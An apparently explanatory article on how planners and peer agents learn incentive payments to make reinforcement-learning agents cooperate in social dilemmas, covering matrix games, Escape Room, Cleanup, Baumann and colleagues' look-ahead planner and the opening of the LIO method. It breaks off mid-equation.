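# Learned Incentives for Cooperation Between Learning Agents in Social Dilemmas

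## Social dilemmas, learning agents, and why paying for cooperation is hard to learn

In a social dilemma, each participant has a reason to defect, meaning to serve itself at the others' expense, although all of them do better if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, farmers who share an irrigation channel are each better off leaving the yearly repairs to their neighbours, but if everyone does so, the channel silts up. Boats that fish the same stock face a similar problem. People resolve such dilemmas through reputation, custom, law and payment. A farmer who would otherwise have stayed at home may help with the repairs if the others pay enough.

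Software agents can fall into the same trap. Researchers often train them with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. When several such agents share an environment and each has its own reward, they often learn to defect. One group of methods tries to prevent this with incentives whose size must be learned by whoever gives them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) trained a planner, a central agent outside the game, to give players extra rewards and punishments that raise their total reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which the players themselves give the incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues,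 2021) returned to a central planner with MetaGrad, a method for longer and more complicated games.

A player's extrinsic reward is the reward it gets from the game itself. An incentive is any additional reward, positive or negative, from a planner or another player. The giver provides the incentive, and the recipient receives it and learns from it. The giver's incentive function is a learned mapping from what it observes, including others' actions, to the incentives it gives.

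### Greed and fear

The smallest social dilemma has two players who each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Both players get R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when R is larger than both P and S, and 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperators do better than a pair taking turns to exploit each other). The players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T exceeds R) or fear (P exceeds S). Baumann and colleagues measure greed as T − R, what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss it avoids by not cooperating with a defector.

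Three classic games differ in just these two numbers. The payoffs below are the ones that Leibo and colleagues give.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Defecting then beats cooperating by

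q × greed + (1 − q) × fear.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the partner does. In Chicken the gain is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates, so defecting is better only against a partner who cooperates more than half the time. In the Stag Hunt the gain is 1 − 2q, so cooperating is better once the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Two cooperating players in a Stag Hunt therefore have no reason to stop, but in the other two games each would gain by defecting, so whatever led them to cooperate has to stay in place.

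Two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in work on learned incentives. Baumann and colleagues use the first, which has payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 in the order R, S, T, P. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the second, with payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2, and the LIO experiments adopted it from that paper. Greed and fear are both 1 in both versions, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. It raises the partner's payoff by 3 in the first version and by 2 in the second.

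Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, stress that any payoffs with T > R > P > S pose the same strategic problem. But the amounts matter to someone who has to pay for cooperation. A payment of slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both versions here. If every payoff were ten times as large, the payment would have to be slightly more than 10.

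### How agents learn, and why two of them end up defecting

Real conflicts seldom come down to one choice. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness belongs to a whole course of behaviour, and they proposed the sequential social dilemma, which plays out over many steps in an environment. The formal setting is a Markov game. The game is always in some state. At each step every player observes the state, or part of it, and picks an action; the actions together give each player a reward and move the game to its next state. A player's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Player i tries to make its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

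Vᵢ = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … )

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the player's own rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything random in the game, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A matrix game is the special case with one state.

To decide whether a Markov game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones, let them play each other, and calculate R, S, T and P from the results. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. A policy counts as defecting if it fires frequently. The resulting payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because aggression is a matter of degree, the experimenter has to choose the cut-off between cooperating and defecting.

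A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead plot two curves in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, showing what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators grows. Fear is present if defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it earns more when many do.

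Most of the agents in these studies learn by policy gradient, alone or with refinements. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network or, in the simplest case, one number that sets the probability of cooperating. After an episode, one complete play of the game, the agent makes the update

θ ← θ + β Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

At step t the agent observed oₜ and sampled action aₜ from its policy π. Gₜ is the discounted reward it collected from then on, and β is the learning rate. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π makes aₜ more likely, so the update strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. An agent that learns only this way is a naive learner. It improves its own reward step by step and ignores that others are learning too.

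Why two naive learners defect is easy to work out for the payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2. Let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected payoff is then

−2 − p + 2q.

Player 1's probability of cooperating has a negative coefficient in its expected payoff, so at every value of p and q the gradient pushes player 1 to cooperate less. The same is true for player 2. Per unit of probability, player 1 gains 1 by reducing its own cooperation but loses 2 when player 2 does the same. If both start at one half, each player's expected payoff falls from −1.5 to −2 as they learn to defect, even though each update would have improved a player's payoff if the other had not changed.

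In the 2020 paper Yang and colleagues work out the same step with incentives included. If player 1 pays η_C when player 2 cooperates and η_D when it defects, the gradient for player 2 changes from −1 to

η_C − η_D − 1.

A payment for cooperation alone must therefore exceed 1 to reverse the drift toward defection. A payment of 0.5 only slows it, and the recipient still ends up defecting.

When the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to the previous round, mutual defection is no longer the only equilibrium. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, earns −1 a round against itself. Naive learners mostly fail to learn this kind of cooperation. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients finished at −1.98 a round on average over 50 runs. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for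 the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, got the same outcome with the payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 and a different learning rule, Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Both agents learned to defect every time.

These results apply to isolated pairs or to populations that meet at random, but selfish agents can learn to cooperate in other settings. Anastassacos and colleagues found that agents who can choose their partners learn to cooperate, because those with a reputation for defecting get fewer future games. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses the same effect for policy gradient. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports cooperation in a population of selfish learners whose learning rates vary, with no added mechanism. When two agents can only play each other, though,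 getting them to cooperate requires changing their rewards or the way they learn.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Much of the evidence on learned incentives comes from two environments. The simpler is Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues designed for the LIO study. ER(N, M) has N players and three places: a start, a lever and a door. A player who goes through the door gets +10, but the door opens only if M other players pull the lever, and each of them gets −1 for pulling it. While fewer than M players are at the lever, any player who moves gets −1 and nobody can leave. There is no penalty for staying put. The episode ends when someone leaves or after five steps. The best collective return, counting only extrinsic reward, is 10 − 1 = 9 in ER(2, 1) and 10 − 2 = 8 in ER(3, 2).

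Escape Room does not quite fit the textbook definition of a social dilemma, because if everyone pulls the lever, nobody leaves and each player loses 1. The group needs some players to pull the lever at a certain loss while others leave, and the extrinsic reward never compensates the players who pull. Other players can make pulling worthwhile by giving them a reward of more than 1, and a player who leaves with 10 has plenty to give.

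There are two variants. In the asymmetric two-player variant, only the first player can leave and only the second can pull the lever. The first loses reward at every step until the second pulls it. In the planner's variant, which Yang and colleagues used in 2021, the players cannot reward each other. Instead, the planner adds between 0 and 2 to each player's reward, and the study subtracts these incentives from the planner's score. With five players and two at the lever, three leave with 10 each and the other two lose 1 each. The planner gives each of those two slightly more than 1, so the best score is just under 26.

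Cleanup is a small grid-based video game that Hughes and colleagues built as a public goods problem. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from a field. Waste builds up in a stretch of water away from the field. As it does, apples grow back more slowly, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Every episode starts just above that level, so no one can collect apples until someone cleans. A player earns more by staying in the field while others clean, but if everyone stays there, no one earns anything. To check that this was a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues made some players unable to clean, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean, and compared the earnings.

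The original game had five players, who could also fine one another. For LIO, Yang and colleagues cut it to two players on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, with episodes of 50 steps. They removed the beam that players could use to tag each other, which rules out punishment as another route to cooperation. They also fixed every player facing upwards, so a player has to walk to the river to clean and cannot do it from the apple field, which makes free-riding more tempting. Because of these changes, results from the smaller game may not hold with five players.

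In Escape Room, the amount an agent loses by cooperating is known. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river gives up apples it could have collected, and the number depends on the state of the river and what the other player is doing. This difference matters to any agent that rewards others for cooperating.

### The payment comes first and the change comes later

Yang and colleagues use ER(2, 1) to explain what goes wrong if we simply give an agent an extra action, "send reward to the other player", and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose player 1 can send 2 units to player 2. Early in training, player 2 rarely pulls the lever. In some episode it pulls the lever through random exploration, and player 1 pays. Player 2 has now earned a total of −1 + 2 = 1 for pulling the lever, so its next update makes pulling a little more likely. After many such updates, generally spread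 over several episodes, player 2 pulls the lever routinely.

Player 1's reward for the episode in which it gave the 2 units includes none of that later benefit. If the units are deducted from its own reward, player 1 loses 2. It may also receive +10 for leaving, but player 2 was already at the lever, so player 1 could have left without giving anything. Policy gradient credits an action with the reward that follows it in the same episode, so it treats giving as a loss and makes it rarer. If nothing is deducted, the reward is the same whether or not player 1 gives, and the update gets no signal about giving.

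In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, a planner tries to maximize V, the players' total extrinsic reward. V depends only on the players' policies, so its derivative with respect to the planner's parameters is zero. The planner can affect V only by changing the players' next updates, an effect that an ordinary learning rule does not take into account.

In the 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues describe the only way they can see for an ordinary planner to succeed despite this, and it depends on luck. The planner rewards the right behavior in an early episode, the players change what they do, and the planner's own reward rises in a later episode. If the planner happens to be rewarding the right behavior again in that later episode, the right action gets the credit. In both of Yang's studies, ordinary learners that could give rewards were unreliable or failed outright on Escape Room.

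The delay does more harm in some games than in others. In the third environment of the 2021 paper, a simulated economy in which the planner sets taxes, the players earn something at any tax rate, so the planner's reward always tracks their behaviour, though one episode late. Escape Room and Cleanup have a payment threshold. Payments below it change neither the recipients' behaviour nor the planner's reward, so a planner that starts with small payments has no gradient to follow.

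The giver could fix its incentive function, let the recipients learn until they settle, measure the result, and only then adjust the function. Yang and colleagues regard this as ideal but reject it because each adjustment would need a full training run of all the players, which takes far too much computation. The alternative is to work out how a small change in an incentive would alter the recipient's next learning step, and how that step would alter the giver's own reward. This takes less computation, but the giver must know or estimate how the recipient learns.

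### Whose reward the payments serve

A planner faces the same delay as a paying player but has a different aim. The planner of Baumann and colleagues maximises the sum of the players' rewards. If it may pay any amount, it can align the players' interests without learning, by giving each player the rewards of all the others on top of its own. But these payments can be very large, and agents do not necessarily learn well from a shared reward. Hughes and colleagues mention the "lazy agent" problem as the reason why simply optimising the group's reward does not work, and Yang and colleagues give the economic counterpart, that dividing all income equally lowers productivity. A learned planner therefore has to find smaller payments aimed at particular behaviour.

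A player that pays, as in LIO, maximises its own extrinsic reward minus some charge for what it gives, not the group's total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2, a player can defect and pay its partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate. The payer then gets slightly less than 0 − 1 = −1, and the partner gets slightly more than −3 + 1 = −2. Both would get −2 under mutual defection. Their total is −3, halfway between the −4 of mutual defection and the −2 of full cooperation, even though both players have done the best they could with the payments on offer. Whether self-interested payments lead to full cooperation therefore depends on who can pay whom.

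The idea of looking ahead at another agent's learning step is older than any of these payment methods. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as LOLA, learning with opponent-learning awareness. A naive learner changes its parameters θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take next. Since that step depends on how agent 1 plays, agent 1 can play in ways that influence what its opponent learns, which is called opponent shaping. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 a round, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. A LOLA agent can influence its opponent only through its own play. In its basic form, it also needs the opponent's parameters and assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption "arrogant", and it is false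 when two LOLA agents meet. A LOLA agent also pursues its own reward rather than the common good. Against a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, so both did better than a pair of naive learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. Baumann and colleagues kept the one-step look-ahead but gave it to a planner that pays the players directly and counts all their rewards equally.

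## A planner that learns rewards and punishments in matrix games

After each round, Baumann and colleagues' planner observes the players' moves and adds a positive or negative amount, up to a fixed cap, to each player's reward. The rest of the game stays the same, and the planner tries to raise the players' total reward, not counting these incentives. An ordinary learning rule gives such a planner no gradient, so Baumann and colleagues derive its update from the learning step the players are about to take.

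### Looking one learning step ahead

Let θᵢ be the parameters of player i's policy and φ the parameters of the planner's incentive function. Vᵢ is player i's expected extrinsic reward, Iᵢ the expected incentive it receives, and V the sum of all the Vᵢ. The method assumes that every player is a naive learner that follows the gradient of what it receives:

Δθᵢ = β ∇ᵢ (Vᵢ + Iᵢ)

Here ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to θᵢ and β is the player's learning rate. Because Iᵢ depends on φ, so does the step Δθᵢ. The planner therefore maximises the total that the players will earn after they have taken their steps. For small steps, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

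V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N) ≈ V(θ₁, …, θ_N) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

The first term on the right does not depend on φ. In the second, φ enters only through the incentive part of each Δθᵢ, since the players' extrinsic gradients do not depend on the planner. Differentiating with respect to φ leaves the planner's update, with β_p as its learning rate:

Δφ = β_p Σᵢ β (∇_φ ∇ᵢ Iᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

For each player, the rule multiplies two quantities. ∇ᵢV is the direction in which a change in player i's policy would raise the total. ∇_φ∇ᵢIᵢ measures how a change in the planner's parameters φ would change player i's next step. The update moves φ so that each player's next step shifts towards a higher total.

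For this, the planner needs the players' parameters, their learning rates, and the way the total depends on their policies. It has all of this information in most of the matrix-game experiments. Baumann and colleagues' published code, *Planning_Agent.py*, calculates ∇ᵢV directly from the payoff table and the partner's current probability of cooperating. The paper proposes that a planner without this information could infer the players' policies from their actions, but does not test the idea.

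Nothing in the rule so far discourages large incentives. Baumann and colleagues add a cost, which changes the update to

Δφ = β_p ( Σᵢ β (∇_φ ∇ᵢ Iᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV − α ∇_φ ‖I‖ ).

‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared expected incentives, so rewards and punishments of the same size contribute equally to the cost. The parameter α sets the weight of the cost.

### One step by hand

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1, and let both players start with a cooperation probability of 0.25. As before, p is player 1's probability and q is player 2's. Player 1's expected extrinsic reward is

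V₁ = 1 − p + 3q,

so cooperating always earns it 1 less than defecting. Adding player 2's reward gives the total

V = 2 + 2p + 2q,

which is 3 at the start and 6 if both always cooperate.

If the planner gives a player x for cooperating and y for defecting, the bonus for cooperating is b = x − y. Player 1's expected incentive is then y + pb, and its expected reward including incentives rises with p at the rate b − 1. Each player in these experiments has a single parameter θ, with p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). A small change in θ therefore changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and this factor is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 at the start.

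With a learning rate of 0.01, player 1's next step is

Δθ₁ = 0.01 × 0.1875 × (b − 1).

If the bonus b is 0, θ₁ falls by about 0.0019 and p by about 0.00035. If b is 1, neither changes, and if b is 2, p rises by 0.00035. Player 2's probability changes by the same amounts. Each unit of probability adds 2 to the total, so the total falls by 0.0014 if b is 0 and rises by 0.0014 if b is 2.

The planner's rule gives the same figure. The total changes with each θ at the rate 0.1875 × 2 = 0.375. Summed over two players, the derivative of the predicted total with respect to b is

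2 × 0.01 × 0.1875 × 0.375 ≈ 0.0014.

The bonus b does not appear in this expression, so the planner's gradient toward a higher bonus is the same at 0.2 as at 0.9, although the players still learn to defect at both values. An ordinary planner has no gradient below the payment threshold, but the look-ahead planner does because it accounts for how a bonus of 0.5 slows the players' drift toward defection.

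The same independence means the main term doesn't indicate when the bonus is large enough, so only the cap and the cost term limit the bonus.

The gradient is also tiny. With plain gradient steps at the planner's learning rate of 0.01, b would rise by 0.000014 an episode and need about 70,000 episodes to reach 1, but the experiments lasted 4,000. *Planning_Agent.py* instead uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient so that steps are close to the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. With steps of about 0.01, b can pass 1 within roughly a hundred episodes.

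The planner's speed matters because the players drift towards defection while it learns. Its gradient is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), which is 0.035 at p = 0.25 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.01. A planner that starts late or learns slowly therefore has to influence players whose policies barely respond any more.

### Why rewards come first and punishments later

In the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. These rewards made both greed and fear negative in the modified game, so it was no longer a social dilemma. Once the players were very likely to cooperate, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. The total amount of incentives it had given levelled off as defection became rare.

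The look-ahead term cannot explain the change, because the players respond only to the difference between x and y. A reward of 2 for cooperating and a punishment of 2 for defecting have the same effect on their next step, but the planner hands out different amounts. If players cooperate with probability p, a planner that only rewards cooperation hands out px on average, and one that only punishes defection hands out (1 − p) times the punishment. Baumann and colleagues conclude that rewarding requires a smaller average total exactly when cooperation is the less common action (p < 1/2).

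The cost parameter of 0.0002 hardly matters at first but later determines which incentive survives. At p = 0.25, one more unit of reward for cooperating raises the predicted total by 0.0014 and costs 0.00007. One more unit of punishment for defecting has the same benefit and costs 0.0002. At p = 0.99, the benefit of either has shrunk to about 0.000004 because the players' policies hardly change. The reward now costs 0.00028, about seventy times the benefit the planner estimates, while the punishment costs 0.000003, slightly less than its benefit. The rule therefore removes the reward and keeps the punishment.

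Because V counts extrinsic reward alone, a punishment also affects the planner's score only through this cost, even though it makes the punished player worse off.

### Three games, with and without the planner

The main experiments have two players with one parameter each, who play 4,000 one-round episodes. The players and the planner all have a learning rate of 0.01. The planner's incentive function is a single-layer neural network that takes the two players' moves and outputs one number per player, between -3 and 3. Baumann and colleagues ran each condition ten times. They kept R at 3 and P at 1 in every game, so their Chicken and Stag Hunt differ slightly from Leibo and colleagues' versions.

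The table gives the average results. Mutual cooperation is the probability that both players cooperate at the end of training. The total is the two players' expected extrinsic reward per round, not counting incentives. To test whether cooperation lasts, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes and let the players learn for 4,000 more.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
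|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Gain from defecting, if the partner cooperates with probability q | 1 | 1.5q − 1 | 1 − 2q |
| Mutual cooperation, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, with planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Total, no planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Total, with planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
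| Total, after switch-off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

The planner brought mutual cooperation to about 99% in all three games, and the results varied by only 0.1 percentage points between runs. The players' total payoff roughly tripled in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken it rose by only about a tenth, from 5.44 to 6.00, because players without a planner do not end up in mutual defection there. Instead, one cooperates and earns 2 while the other defects and earns 3.5. The planner's main effect in Chicken is to end this unequal split.

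What happens after the incentives are switched off depends on which outcomes are Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation almost disappeared without the incentives. The average total payoff was still 2.60, with a standard deviation of 0.69, compared with 2 for mutual defection. In some runs, one player must therefore have kept cooperating fairly often while the other exploited it.

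Mutual cooperation is not stable in Chicken either, but the incentive to leave it is weaker, since defecting against a partner who almost always cooperates gains about 0.5. The average was 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points between runs. More episodes would probably have lowered the average further, because the pure-strategy equilibria are the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

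The Stag Hunt needs the planner only temporarily. Both players start with a 0.25 probability of cooperating, below the 0.5 at which cooperating becomes the better choice, so without the planner they move to mutual defection. Once the planner has raised both probabilities past that point, the players need no more incentives. Mutual cooperation rose slightly after the planner was switched off, from 99.1% to 99.6%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that temporary incentives of limited total size can secure lasting cooperation in a game of this kind, while the other two games need intervention that continues but becomes rare.

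That conclusion depends on the starting point as well as the payoffs. All runs begin at a cooperation probability of 0.25. If the Stag Hunt players had started well above 0.5, they would have learned to cooperate without a planner.

### Redistributing instead of adding

A planner may not be able to create rewards out of nothing. In the revenue-neutral variant, the incentives in each round must add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Baumann and colleagues also tested a variant with estimated gradients, in which the planner has to work from sampled play. The averages over ten runs, with standard deviations, are:

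| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | | | |
| Exact gradients | 98.7% ± 0.1 | 99.0% ± 0.1 | 99.1% ± 0.1 |
| Exact, revenue-neutral | 91.4% ± 1.0 | 98.9% ± 0.1 | 69.2% ± 45.3 |
| Estimated gradients | 61.3% ± 20.0 | 52.2% ± 18.6 | 96.0% ± 1.2 |
| **Average incentives per round** | | | |
| Exact gradients | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Exact, revenue-neutral | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
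| Estimated gradients | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

The averages cover the whole of training and appear to add up the absolute amounts for both players. *main.py*, the script for the ten-player version, calculates them that way, and the Stag Hunt average of 4.89 is more than one player could receive under a cap of 3. With exact gradients, the planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma thus handed out an average of 0.77 a round in rewards and punishments combined, and the players' final total was about 4 higher than without it.

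Redistribution worked as well as free payment in Chicken, somewhat less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and unreliably in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that it works in Chicken because players already want to avoid mutual defection, so the planner only has to prevent one player from defecting against a cooperator, which it can do by moving reward from the defector to the cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, they argue, the most effective intervention is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, and pure redistribution can do neither.

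This is only part of the explanation, because redistribution can solve the Stag Hunt in principle. Suppose the planner takes t from the defector and gives it to the cooperator whenever the two players choose differently. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 3 for cooperating and 2 − t for defecting. Against a defector, a player gets t for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If t is more than 1, cooperating is better in both cases. A transfer of more than 1 is also enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more than 0.5 is enough in Chicken.

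The wide spread suggests a different problem. Seven runs close to 99% and three close to zero would give exactly the reported mean of 69.2% and standard deviation of 45.3 points. If so, the planner either solved the game or failed entirely, and timing may have made the difference, because two things slow the planner and make it more likely to act too late. First, the players' total in the Stag Hunt is 2 + 4pq, so a change in one player's cooperation affects the total in proportion to how often the other cooperates. As both drift towards defection, the planner's gradient fades even faster than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Second, redistribution builds up the bonus more slowly. *Planning_Agent.py* computes a raw incentive for each player and then transfers half the difference between them, so a given difference produces only half the bonus it would in the unrestricted game.

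### When the planner has to estimate

Exact gradients are available only because the game is a table with four entries. For other cases Baumann and colleagues replace them with policy-gradient estimates. If τ is a complete episode, R(τ) the players' total extrinsic reward in it and Rᵢᵖ(τ) the sum of player i's incentives, the two factors of the update become

∇ᵢV ≈ E( ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(τ) R(τ) )

∇_φ∇ᵢIᵢ ≈ E( ∇_φ log π_φ(τ) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(τ) Rᵢᵖ(τ) ).

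Here log πᵢ(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of player i's actions, and π_φ is the planner's policy, from which the formula samples incentives at random. The planner in the published code instead calculates incentives from the players' moves, so the code differentiates the incentives directly and needs no log-probability for the planner.

With these estimates, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and the planner handed out four to eleven times as much. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation stayed at 96.0%, but the planner handed out 4.89 a round on average, close to the maximum of 6 for two players. Baumann and colleagues think cooperation stayed high there because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so flawed incentives can still lead to it.

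The code suggests a reason for both the overspending and the weaker cooperation. The rule multiplies two averages, and each should come from many episodes. *Planning_Agent.py* estimates both from the same single round. For each player it takes the derivative g of the log-probability of the move just made, which is 1 − p for cooperating and −p for defecting, and uses it in both factors. The result pushes the player's incentive for that move in proportion to

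g² × (total extrinsic reward − 1.9).

The square is never negative, and every outcome in the three games has a total payoff of at least 2, so the program raises the incentive after every round, whatever the players did. The increase is small after mutual defection, but the program also raises a lone defector's incentive, whereas the exact rule would lower the incentive for defecting. The incentives for both moves can then climb towards the cap, and the gap between them, which is all that influences the players, shrinks.

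A later re-implementation supports this reading. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a student project at ETH Zürich, Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) reprogrammed the method with estimated gradients and averaged over batches of 1,024 rounds instead of one. They found that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 100% cooperation with both simple and larger policy networks, and they attribute the improvement to the batch size. The earlier poor results with estimated values therefore seem to come from noisy and biased estimation in one program, and the look-ahead rule can work from sampled play, at least in a one-round game.

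Ji and colleagues did not reproduce the original planner's sparing use of incentives, though. Their planner pushed its incentives to the cap even when they penalised large ones. If they made the penalty too strong, the planner gave nothing and the players went back to defecting. They attribute this to the first-order approximation, which makes the planner's objective linear in the incentives. The objective in the worked step is also linear, since the gradient for the bonus is 0.0014 at any size of bonus. A linear objective tends to push incentives to either the maximum or zero, and intermediate amounts depend on a delicate balance with the penalty.

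### Ten players

Baumann and colleagues also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0, and the payoffs in between are interpolated linearly. With the planner, the average probability of cooperating rose from 0.25 to a high level. Without it, the players converged on mutual defection. The paper shows this result as curves and, unlike for two players, gives no averages over ten runs. The published *main.py* does one run of 2,000 episodes per condition.

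The paper concludes that the approach "scales easily" to more players, but this game is an easy test of that. On a straight line, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds one third to the reward of each of the nine others, which makes 3 altogether. These are the same amounts as in the two-player game. They stay the same however many others cooperate, so the total is

10 + 2 × (the sum of the ten cooperation probabilities).

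The planner's problem is the worked step repeated separately for each of the ten players, and each player needs a bonus of more than 1. A harder test would be a game in which the value of one player's cooperation depends on what the others do, as in Escape Room when two players must be at the lever to open the door.

### Games with more than one step

Baumann's (2022) University College London thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the matrix-game results unchanged and adds an experiment in the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, move around a 3×3 grid that holds one red or blue coin at a time. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Picking up a coin therefore raises the players' total reward by 1 if the colour matches and lowers it by 1 if it doesn't. If both players pick up coins of either colour,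 each has an expected reward of zero.

As in the matrix games, the planner observed the full state and all actions, and it received the players' value estimates for calculating gradients. The cap was 1. To keep training stable, Baumann lowered the cost parameter to almost zero, added a term that forced the planner to explore, and clipped unusually large updates. He ran the game five times, each for 250,000 episodes of 100 steps.

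The players' total reward ended above zero in every run, though only slightly in some, and no run reached full cooperation. Gains were often unequal, and in one run a player did much worse than the zero it would have earned without a planner. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished players for picking up coins regardless of whether they were the right colour, so that one player collected more of everything. Learning also took more than 100,000 episodes. He calls the results mixed and the training brittle.

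Ji and colleagues also studied two of Leibo and colleagues' sequential social dilemmas, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. If both are near when one catches it, each gets 5. Otherwise, the catcher gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Ji and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of episodes in which the wolves caught the prey together.

The method as Baumann and colleagues describe it made training fail in Wolfpack. Ji and colleagues see a weakness in how it adds up all the incentives in an episode. A player may act cooperatively at one moment and selfishly at the next, but the same sum determines how the incentives change the probability of every action it took. Ji and colleagues changed the method so that each step's incentive affects only the action taken at that step. Training then succeeded, but the wolves hunted together no more often than wolves trained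 without a planner. The changed method had no visible effect in Gathering either.

This negative result provides only limited evidence. The researchers write that none of them had trained reinforcement learning agents before, and they capped the incentives at 0.05 a step, the same as a wolf's penalty for each step without food, while catching the prey is worth 1 or 5. But the planner also achieved only partial cooperation in the Coin Game, where the cap was as large as the reward for a coin. In a matrix game each action is either cooperation or defection, so the planner needs only to find the sign and size of one bonus per player. When cooperation depends on which coin to leave alone or when to wait for a partner, the planner must also work out which of many actions to reward, and there is only weak evidence that this version of the method can do so.

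## How players learn to reward one another: the LIO algorithm

Baumann and colleagues use a planner outside the game whose objective includes every player's reward. In LIO, the players reward each other, and each does so only to increase its own extrinsic reward. Each player has two separately trained parts. Its policy chooses actions and learns by ordinary policy gradient from all the reward the player receives, including rewards from other players. Its incentive function sets the rewards the player gives to others and learns from how those rewards later affected the player's own extrinsic reward.

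LIO deals with the delay between a payment and its effect by letting the recipients learn first and adjusting the payments afterwards.

### One iteration

Yang and colleagues train all the players at once by repeating four steps.

1. The players play a training episode. At each time step they choose their actions and disclose them, the incentive functions set the payments, and each player receives its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it.
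2. Each player takes one policy-gradient step on that combined reward.
3. The players play a test episode with their updated policies.
4. Each player adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own extrinsic reward in the test episode, less a charge for what it paid in the training episode.

In symbols, player j receives at time t the total reward

rⱼ(t) = eⱼ(t) + Σ_{i≠j} gᵢⱼ(t).

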